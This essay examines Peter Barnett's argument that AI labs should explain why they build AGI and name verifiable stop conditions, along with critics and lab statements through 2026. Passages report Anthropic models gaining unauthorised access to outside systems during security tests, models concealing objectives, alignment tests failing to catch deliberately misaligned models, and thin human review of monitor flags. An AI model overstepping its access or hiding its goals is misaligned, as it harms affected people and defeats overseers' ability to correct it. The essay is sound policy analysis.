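# Peter Barnett's argument that AI labs should say why they are building AGI

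## What Barnett asks the labs to say, and why

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for a hypothetical system that equals or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and the companies trying to build AGI each have their own wording. Frontier labs, or just labs, are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

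Much of the worry about AGI concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system were more capable than the people in charge of it, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the worst case everyone dies, and the chance of this is called "extinction risk". Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

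The chief executives of the three labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have said publicly that they take extinction risk seriously. All three signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

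The three labs have kept building AI since the statement. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, described the signatories as warning about a technology they were building themselves. On the day of the statement, Sara Goudarzi (2023) asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why anyone would release and keep improving something they feared so much, when AI, unlike a tsunami, is under human control. She also quoted Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who thought the talk of monsters distracted from what the companies were already doing, such as data theft and pollution. In September 2026 ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, again reported technology leaders saying that their own systems could endanger humanity.

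Peter Barnett does technical governance research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. On 17 October 2023 he published *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In this short post, he turns a question like Goudarzi's into a specific request and drafts the answer he would like to see.

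### The argument

Barnett makes the case in a few short paragraphs. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Three of the big labs accept that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's existence.
2. Their leaders admit that they do not know how to build safe, aligned AGI. Their best plan is to pass the problem to another AI and hope that it can find a solution.
3. Trying to build something that you cannot control, and that you think could kill everyone, is a bad idea by default.
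4. Only special circumstances could make it reasonable.
5. Labs that carry on should therefore tell the public and policymakers which circumstances they have in mind, and should stop if those circumstances no longer hold.

Barnett does not name the three labs, though the ones whose chief executives signed in May fit the description. Their signatures only partly support his opening premise, because the statement gives no probability and does not mention misalignment, and extinction could also come from people misusing AI. The executives also signed as individuals, so Altman's signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI as a company thinks its products might do.

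The premise about control is better supported. In a footnote Barnett gives two versions of the plan to pass the problem to AI: an automated alignment researcher, which is an AI that does alignment research, and scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. OpenAI had announced a project along these lines in July 2023. Its Superalignment team had four years and a fifth of the company's computing power to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. The hope was that people would only have to align the next generation of models, which would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and could then use those models to help align the generation after.

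Three years later, the labs have delegated much more to AI, but they still haven't solved alignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". AI agents led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI monitors at the company flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

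That last finding matters most for Barnett's argument, because the plan works only if people can tell a trustworthy AI helper from an untrustworthy one. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent doing AI research could influence the training of its successors, so that each generation inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the one before. People at the labs still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions. But the labs are now delegating AI research in general, including work that makes models more capable, which goes well beyond the help with alignment that Barnett described.

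Barnett treats it as obvious that building AGI under these conditions is bad, and he offers no calculation. He also leaves out the benefits of AGI, which are a large part of the labs' own reasons for building it. A reader who thinks AGI would end most disease might accept some extinction risk in exchange, even without special circumstances, and would then reject the claim that only special circumstances could make building reasonable. Barnett's own wording of this claim is milder than the numbered version. He writes that certain reasons would make building "a more reasonable thing to do", which leaves open whether they would make it right.

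Barnett's only stated reason for the labs to explain themselves publicly is that otherwise they should not be surprised if others think them reckless. A more practical reason is that if a lab is building AGI because of some fact about the world, other people may be able to check that fact or even change it. A government that knows a lab would stop if its rivals did has a basis for negotiation, which it would not have if it had heard only that AI is risky and that the lab is being careful.

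### Four reasons and what would end them

Barnett gives four examples of reasons that could make building AGI more defensible. A lab may think that a less safety-focused lab would otherwise build AGI first. It may fear multipolar scenarios, in which several competing actors have powerful AI and nobody is in overall charge. It may worry about competition from other countries, especially China. Or it may believe that researchers need to work with large models to learn how to align larger ones, which are coming soon anyway.

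Each of these reasons depends on facts that could change, so each implies a stop condition, meaning a checkable fact that would lead the lab to stop or pause. Barnett proposes no conditions himself and leaves that to the labs. Those in the table are inferences from his four reasons.

| Reason for building | What it assumes | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A less careful lab would get there first | A rival is close behind and takes fewer precautions | The rivals verifiably stop, or adopt safeguards at least as strict |
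| Several competing AGIs would be dangerous | The lab can get far enough ahead to prevent that outcome | Governments enforce a single joint project, or the lab loses any realistic chance of a decisive lead |
| China is competing | Chinese developers will press on whatever this lab does | China and the United States agree to stop and can check on each other, or good evidence shows that Chinese developers have given up |
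| Alignment research needs large models, and larger ones are coming anyway | Existing models are too weak to learn from, and the lab cannot prevent further scaling | Researchers can do the work on existing models, or governments enforce a limit on new ones |

Some of these reasons are weaker than they first look. A lab that enters the race because it fears many competing AGIs adds another competitor, so its reason holds only if it expects to get well ahead of the others or bring them into a joint arrangement, and it should say which. Barnett himself marks a gap in the argument from alignment research when he writes that "some other factor" means bigger models are on the way, without naming the factor. That factor is most likely competition, in which case the argument depends on the arguments about a careless rival or China and fails if they do. It also justifies building only what alignment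 researchers need to study, which may be much less than a lab would like to sell.

Most of these conditions concern what other people do. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are each building AGI because they distrust the other two. Each can truthfully say that it would stop if the others did, and all three can carry on indefinitely. If all three published that condition, anyone could see that a joint stop would satisfy every one of them, and that no lab would have to go first. Publication would show how much of the race comes from mutual distrust, but the labs would still need a way to check on one another to bring about a joint stop.

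A lab that gives several reasons also has to say whether it would stop when one of them no longer applies or only when none of them do. Otherwise it can always fall back on whichever reason is left. For example, a lab that cites both a careless American rival and China would presumably keep going if the American rival stopped.

### The model statement

Barnett ends with a short statement of the kind he would like a lab to publish. It has five parts.

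1. **Admission of the danger.** The lab says that it is trying to build AGI, and that this is very dangerous and could cause human extinction.
2. **The specific situation.** It says that it is doing so because of the particular situation it is in.
3. **Regret.** It wishes it did not have to.
4. **The claim to lower the risk.** It believes that its building AGI reduces the chance of human extinction.
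5. **Stop conditions.** Outside this situation it would stop, and if it noticed certain "specific, verifiable observations about the world" it would strongly consider stopping.

Two footnotes make the demand harder to evade. In one, Barnett extends it from labs that are trying to build AGI to labs that scale AI systems to levels not known to be safe. Without this extension, a lab could use the loose definition of AGI to deny that it is building it, and describe each new model as a modest improvement on the last. In the other, he insists that labs specify the situation that forces them to build. A lab that cited only "competitive pressure" would be repeating his sentence without giving the specifics he asks for.

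The regret in Barnett's statement distinguishes labs that are building AGI because they have no better option, and would be relieved to see the race end, from labs that would build it even without rivals because they want the results. Only the first kind can honestly publish the statement, and it would be important for readers to know if a lab was the second kind.

The most important requirement for the stop conditions is that they be "verifiable". A lab could meet it by promising to stop once inspectors had confirmed that two named rivals had halted their largest training runs, but not by promising to stop if the risks became unacceptable, since the lab itself would judge that. Barnett's conditions are also about the world outside the lab, unlike those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which concern the company's own models and safeguards. One weakness of his draft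 is that the lab says it "would stop" if its situation were different, but would only "strongly consider" stopping on seeing the evidence that it is different. A lab could therefore publish the statement word for word, observe everything on its list, and still continue after considering whether to stop.

### Does building lower the risk?

The claim that building AGI reduces the chance of extinction is the hardest of the five parts to check. Suppose, for example, that a lab estimates extinction risk at 10% if it takes part in the race and 12% if it stays out, because it is more careful than whoever would replace it at the front. Taking part then seems to lower the risk by two percentage points, and the lab can honestly sign Barnett's statement.

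But the 10% may leave out the lab's own effect on the race. The lab can speed up the race by publishing results that others copy, drawing in investors, and giving its rivals a reason to hurry and cut their safety testing short. If that adds three points, the risk is 13% with the lab in the race and 12% without it, so building raises the risk by one point. Any acceleration that adds more than two points outweighs the benefit of the lab's greater care.

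Nobody can measure these quantities to within a point or two, so the sign of the answer depends on guesswork about how rivals would behave if the lab did not exist. The lab also has an obvious interest in underestimating its own effect on the pace of the race. To make the claim credible, it would have to publish that estimate along with the two headline figures, so that others could dispute it.

The comparison also covers only two courses of action. If a verified halt by every lab would cut the risk to 2%, then 10% and 12% are both terrible, and the lab's choice between them matters much less than whether anyone is trying to arrange the halt. Barnett's statement allows for this third option, because a lab that publishes its stop conditions tells the world what such a halt would need to include.

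### How far the demand goes

Barnett asks the labs to explain why they are building AGI, and to stop only if the facts behind their explanation change. By contrast, an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, as Goudarzi recounts. Barnett says the labs' attempt to build AGI is "a very bad idea", but he does not give a number for extinction risk, say whether any of the four reasons is sound, or propose anyone to check whether a lab's conditions have been met.

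Barnett goes further in an undated forum note, urging people in AI safety to work towards halting the growth of AI capabilities as soon as possible, before anyone has a full plan for what comes next. The 2023 request does not depend on that view, since a lab could believe all four reasons, publish all five parts of the statement, and still continue training its next model.

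## Responses to the demand: too little, too much or too costly

Most of the LessWrong readers who responded to Barnett's proposal agreed that labs should say more about the danger. They disagreed about how much to ask for and what harm honesty would do to a lab.

### Publishing estimates first

One commenter wanted to start with a smaller step, a page on each lab's website giving its views on the risk from powerful AI. The commenter drafted an example with invented figures, in which a lab's leaders put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at about 10%, and the chance of an AI from their own lab doing so within five years at about 3%. It also gives figures for an AI taking over much of the world mostly on its own (10%) and for AI helping terrorists kill a billion people (3%). The lab would link to this page whenever it used a vague word like "catastrophe" elsewhere.

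A lab could publish such a page without explaining why it is building AGI or committing itself to anything. The commenter would have accepted even very optimistic figures, because outsiders could then see where they disagreed with the lab. But the page would not connect the figures to any decision. Labs that put the risk at 1% and 10% could both carry on, and readers would not learn what figure would make either stop.

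Anthropic has since produced something similar. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and introduced regular Risk Reports, which it said "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026), though most of the ratings are in words rather than numbers. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

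The August report has figures for one danger, a well-resourced group making a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. Because Anthropic published its inputs, Mowshowitz can identify several that he thinks are too low, which is the kind of argument the commenter hoped for.

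For misalignment, Anthropic gives only a verbal rating, which it raised from "very low" to "low" in August. The rating covers only existing models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both judgements can be right, since this summer's models may be fairly safe even if later ones are not, but Anthropic's rating does not cover those later models.

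METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. A low rating that depends on weak models will not last as the models improve. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

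### What candour costs

A second commenter worried that a lab could suffer if it were the only one to speak out. In the commenter's example, OpenAI announces a 10% chance that its AGI will kill over a billion people, while Meta keeps calling such talk fearmongering. Business customers might not want to be seen buying from a company that says it could end the world when a rival sells much the same product without the warning. Regulators might also go after OpenAI and treat Meta lightly. OpenAI would then lose business to a less worried lab because it had been honest, which would also be bad for safety.

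One commenter replied that Dario Amodei had already put the chance of his technology ending civilisation at about 25%, with no significant loss to Anthropic. The commenter seems to have quoted the top of a range, since *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives Amodei's 2023 estimate as 10% to 25%. Amodei did give a flat 25% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but that was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. The reply still holds, because a customer who would leave over 25% would probably also leave over 10%. An official company page might alarm customers more than a remark in an interview, although the commenter doubted that the difference would be large.

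A harder test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger gave his estimate in a public reply agreeing with Coxon, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took the reply for a public relations blunder or a marketing trick. The author Cal Newport found the agreement from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's claims. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI.

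Less dramatic admissions have brought bad press too. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had handled a large volume of contractor traffic without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web reported this under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The uproar did not stop Anthropic, which still filed to go public in October. This is only weak evidence that a lab can safely speak alone, because OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had issued alarming warnings of their own a few days before Coxon resigned. A nervous customer would not have found Anthropic's closest rival much more reassuring.

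The commenter who proposed the risk pages had suggested that labs publish them simultaneously, so that none would stand out as the dangerous one. The labs' leaders had done something similar with the *Statement on AI Risk*, but Meta, the dismissive rival in the second commenter's example, did not take part. Labs that publish together can still look dangerous next to one that stays out.

The commenter also mentioned a possible antitrust problem, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Publishing separate risk estimates on the same day seems like mild coordination, because each lab could still build and sell what it liked. A joint promise to stop building would be much closer to an agreement to limit supply. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued several AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Barnett's proposal requires no such agreement, because each lab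 would publish its own stop conditions.

### Motives and methods

Another commenter thought Barnett was asking for too little, and wanted labs to say which of their motives are altruistic and which are about personally benefiting from AGI. The commenter thought one could at least argue that humanity needs AGI to make further technical progress, but found it much harder to defend risking everyone's lives so that a lab's chief executive lives long enough to use life-extending technology. The commenter also wanted labs to publish real estimates of the risk, with the data and methods behind them.

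An honest answer about motives, like the regret in Barnett's model statement, would help show which labs would carry on even if their stated reason no longer applied. But nobody can check a statement about motives, and most people at a lab probably have several.

A lab's sacrifices may be better evidence of its motives than its stated reasons. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, challenged Anthropic's record, citing computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied by listing steps that had cost the company money and helped safety, including support for SB 53, a California law on transparency in AI development, and aggressive filters on biological questions. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. It would be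 more useful to ask labs for facts about their incentives, such as how much their leaders stand to gain by carrying on, because outsiders can check those.

The request for methods is easier to meet, and Anthropic has partly met it. In the August report it breaks its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. It divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The expected harm from each kind is a product of three terms:

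*chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

Adding the three products gives the total. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses the terms in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so a reader cannot multiply them. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he does not know how anyone would measure the terms. The claims are also not independent. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and Anthropic accepts that many of the later claims would fail if the models did have them.

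METR's reviews of two editions of Anthropic's Risk Report show how much an outsider can judge from the evidence. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its rating of "very low". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, they agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

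By then METR had access to much more non-public material. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy if the race is dangerous. It also means that competition limits how much of its reasoning a lab can safely publish, even though competition is one of the main reasons Barnett suggests a lab might give for building AGI. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, and this may be about as much as the public can expect while the race continues.

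### Explaining without pausing alone

LessWrong later included Barnett's post in its annual review of older posts. A reviewer endorsed it but thought that a responsible developer, rather than pausing unilaterally, should talk openly about its extraordinary situation, the benefits and drawbacks of its options, its views on risk, and what it would do if the world were different. According to the reviewer, no lab had done this, and Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* did not count.

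A careful lab that stops while its rivals continue may lose its best researchers and its influence over the rest of the industry, and AGI arrives anyway. But every lab can make this argument, including one that overestimates how careful it is.

Barnett and the reviewer disagree less than it may appear, because Barnett wants a lab to stop only once its reason for building no longer holds. They disagree only about what a lab should do when this happens and its rivals keep building. For example, a lab might say it needs large models for alignment research, then find that existing models are good enough. Barnett would want this lab to stop, and the reviewer presumably would not.

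Labs may also explain less if people treat every explanation as a promise. One participant in the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* wanted frank interviews asking Anthropic's leaders why they were building a technology they thought had a decent chance of killing everyone. The participant distinguished documents that describe what a lab expects to do from documents that bind it, and suspected that labs avoid putting their real thinking into the binding kind. The other participant thought it mostly good that a published policy makes backing out harder. Barnett's draft, in which the lab would only "strongly consider" stopping, is closer to the descriptive kind, so a lab may be more willing to fill it in honestly.

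### Risks imposed on other people

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks the companies would have no right to take this gamble even if they explained it. He compares them to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström accepts that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But it endangers eight billion people, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and the companies, unlike the driver, have not asked permission.

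Häggström does not demand zero risk. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure but says his is well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

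Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the 35th release. With several companies each releasing several models a year, there could be 35 releases in less than a decade. A lab that published an acceptable-looking figure for only its next model would therefore leave out most of the danger.

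Häggström's argument about consent is more cautious than the taxi story suggests. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No such election has taken place. He rejects the medical standard of individual informed consent, under which a patient can refuse a treatment, because almost no large project would go ahead if everyone on Earth could veto a technology that affected them. He adds that the companies would need democratic consent even if nobody died, because success would also transform work and the rest of society.

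Häggström considers several explanations for why the companies carry on, including the beliefs that someone else would build AGI anyway and that it is best for humanity if their own company gets there first. These overlap with Barnett's examples of reasons for building. Häggström thinks they help explain the race but insists that they don't automatically excuse it. He compares a company that builds because others will, and because it benefits from doing so, to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

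The best reply to Häggström is that a lab may be unable to spare people the risk. If its rivals will build AGI regardless, the public faces the danger whatever the lab does, and a careful lab might reduce it. Häggström also leaves a problem with democratic consent unresolved, since American voters could approve a risk that falls equally on people in Sweden or Kenya. These points weaken the charge against a single lab but not against the labs as a group, because together they create the risk that each describes as unavoidable.

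While the companies stay vague, their employees can speak for themselves. In a 2025 forum post, Bagiński and Buteau (who writes as Ishual) urged lab staff who fear extinction to say publicly that the race is unacceptable and that they would prefer a ban on AGI. They wrote that staff need not resign, and that an employee could promise to cooperate if enough others did and to compete hard otherwise. They also urged staff with influence to press their lab to let colleagues speak without retaliation, and to say publicly if it refuses.

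Bagiński and Buteau's main reason is that silence prevents common knowledge. Hundreds of employees may each be worried, but each will expect to be alone in objecting unless they know the others are worried too. They also think working at a lab gradually changes people's values, and that quiet worriers give cover to colleagues who joined for money or status.

Coxon, Hubinger and Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks did much of this in September 2026, the last two without leaving their jobs. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. In the posts Axios quotes, however, neither he nor Hubinger called for a ban, and Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Employees can say how frightened they are, but they cannot speak for the company about what would make it stop.

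### Where the views part

These views differ partly on whether public statements change what labs do. Barnett, Bagiński and Buteau think that openness lets other people act, whereas Häggström expects companies to follow their incentives whatever they say or hear. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain evidence for both sides. They have allowed METR and Mowshowitz to find specific faults, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of them. But Anthropic raised its misalignment rating between February and August, and concluded both times that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. That conclusion may have been right, since the higher rating was still "low", but Anthropic had not tied a decision to any particular rating, so outsiders could not tell how much worse the rating would have to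 get before the conclusion changed.

They also disagree about whether a good reason can justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lab proved its participation in the race cut the risk of extinction from 12% to 10%. The LessWrong reviewer would let it continue, but Häggström would still object, because 10% is far more than he would accept and the public has not agreed to it. He wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements, and he thinks polls already show that a quiet majority in the West favors slowing down.

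## Why the labs say they are building AGI

One commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that OpenAI had already explained why it was building AGI, and asked whether Barnett would be happy if other labs wrote something similar. The commenter meant "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay OpenAI published under Sam Altman's name in February 2023.

### OpenAI's answer in 2023

Altman admitted in the essay that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse and drastic accidents, and that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". He still favored going ahead, mainly because he thought the benefits, such as greater abundance and new scientific knowledge, were so large that society neither could nor should permanently stop developing AGI.

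He also had an argument about timing. AGI could arrive soon or late, and AI could then advance from AGI to far more powerful systems slowly or quickly, which AI researchers call a slow or fast "takeoff". Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Computing power gets cheaper and more plentiful over time. If AGI arrives late, its developers can immediately run it on a huge stock of existing chips, and it may improve very fast. Researchers call this unused stock a "compute overhang".
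2. If AGI arrives early, there are fewer chips to spare, and each further jump has to wait for more hardware.
3. The slower takeoff gives researchers time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and gives society time to adapt.

Altman thought an early arrival would also make coordination easier. He said elsewhere that AGI seemed to need so much computing power that the world would know who was working on it. That is more likely to be true while computing power is expensive.

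This argument would support building AGI soon even if OpenAI had no careless rivals. Its weak point is the assumption that the supply of chips grows by itself, when the labs' own spending drives much of that growth. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had $750 billion in computing commitments by October 2026.

The slow takeoff is also in doubt. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* quotes Pachocki as strongly expecting the current speed to continue into this process. Altman could still reply that a later start would have led to an even faster takeoff.

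Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Altman's essay. He thought Altman had undersold the benefits of AGI, and he agreed that society should not give it up forever. They disagreed about the pace. Altman wanted to release gradually stronger systems so that nobody would have to get AGI right on the first attempt. Soares thought experience with weak systems would not prepare anyone for the hardest problems, and he suspected the plan was a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work. Altman also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares accepted the connection but thought safety was so far behind that researchers could spend many years catching up without further advances in capabilities.

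In the draft, Altman said that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing its models shifted. Soares found this too vague and asked for more detail. Altman instead added "around continuous deployment", so the promise covered how OpenAI releases models but not whether it trains them. The commenter who recommended the essay to Barnett conceded that it did not discuss what would make OpenAI stop.

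### Admitting the danger

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to tell investors what could go wrong, as American companies must. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that some of its own people share this concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

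Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

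Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills is comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, and Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with how serious he thinks the danger is.

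The filing also has the wrong audience for Barnett's purposes. Its risk disclosures are written for investors and do not have to justify the business to people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which assumes that someone should develop advanced AI.

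OpenAI says in *AI progress and recommendations* that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". This is weaker than the admission in Barnett's model statement, since a catastrophe does not have to kill everyone. Pachocki went a little further in September, calling for "extreme caution" and saying he was concerned that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly.

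### The situation that is supposed to justify it

Anthropic's explanation is close to the first of Barnett's four examples, a lab that fears a less careful rival. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call building AI a "calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. They think that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers less focused on safety. For the reasoning, they refer readers to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the March 2023 essay that the LessWrong reviewer did not accept as an answer to Barnett.

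Askell and colleagues also say that Anthropic sells Claude instead of only studying it because commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The same argument would apply to almost any profitable product.

Amodei is more specific about who else might build AGI. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a serious reason, but the danger he has in mind may not be extinction. One commenter on Barnett's post thought China was perhaps less likely than some other countries to kill everyone by accident, and more likely to succeed in making Communist Party rule permanent. A lab that fears permanent dictatorship might accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it. It could not then sign Barnett's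 statement, which says that building AGI makes extinction less likely.

Fear of authoritarian states is also a reason to stay ahead of them, but staying ahead may not require going as fast as possible. Amodei seems to agree. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says there are other ways to restrain China and the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

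OpenAI is more positive about competition. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Barnett imagined a lab that builds AGI because it is worried about several competing AGIs, whereas OpenAI thinks rivalry between companies protects the public. Competition may well protect people from a single company that controls everything, but it also makes it harder for any one company to slow down. Because OpenAI welcomes its rivals, it cannot easily argue that they leave it no choice but to build AGI.

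Barnett's last example, that alignment researchers need large models to work on, is weaker now if Amodei is right about current models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Soares thought at the time that there were years of useful work to do. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is true, alignment researchers already have plenty to study and do not need the next, larger model. Amodei uses this point to argue for slowing down, but it is also an argument against one of the main reasons for continuing at all.

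### Do the labs wish they didn't have to?

The commenter who brought up Altman's essay doubted that labs had the attitude "we wish we didn't have to build AGI". Another commenter on Barnett's post mentioned a talk by Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture. In it, Leahy said the heads of the labs had all told him roughly what Barnett wanted them to say. This evidence is second-hand, and a private remark does not commit a company to anything.

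The closest published match is in Claude's constitution, where Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. They say competition, lack of time and immature science affect how Anthropic treats Claude and the rest of the world, but they still take full responsibility for the company's actions.

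The constitution, which is written mainly for Claude to read, even contains an apology to Claude for any unnecessary harm to it, if its interests turn out to matter morally. The regret is also narrower than in Barnett's statement. The wiser civilisation that the constitution describes would still be building advanced AI, only more carefully, whereas the lab in Barnett's statement wishes it did not have to build AGI.

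Amodei is less reluctant. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone building AGI reluctantly might agree that it is infeasible, but would be unlikely to call it undesirable. His three reasons are the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be built safely. Only the first depends on a race, so he would presumably want to build AGI even if every rival disappeared, though perhaps more slowly. OpenAI is even blunter, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in its November statement.

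### Can the benefits wait?

Barnett's model statement leaves out the benefits of AGI. A lab could keep building AGI for those benefits even if doing so raised the risk of extinction.

Amodei mainly cites the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he thinks people who could have been saved will die if it is delayed. His father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

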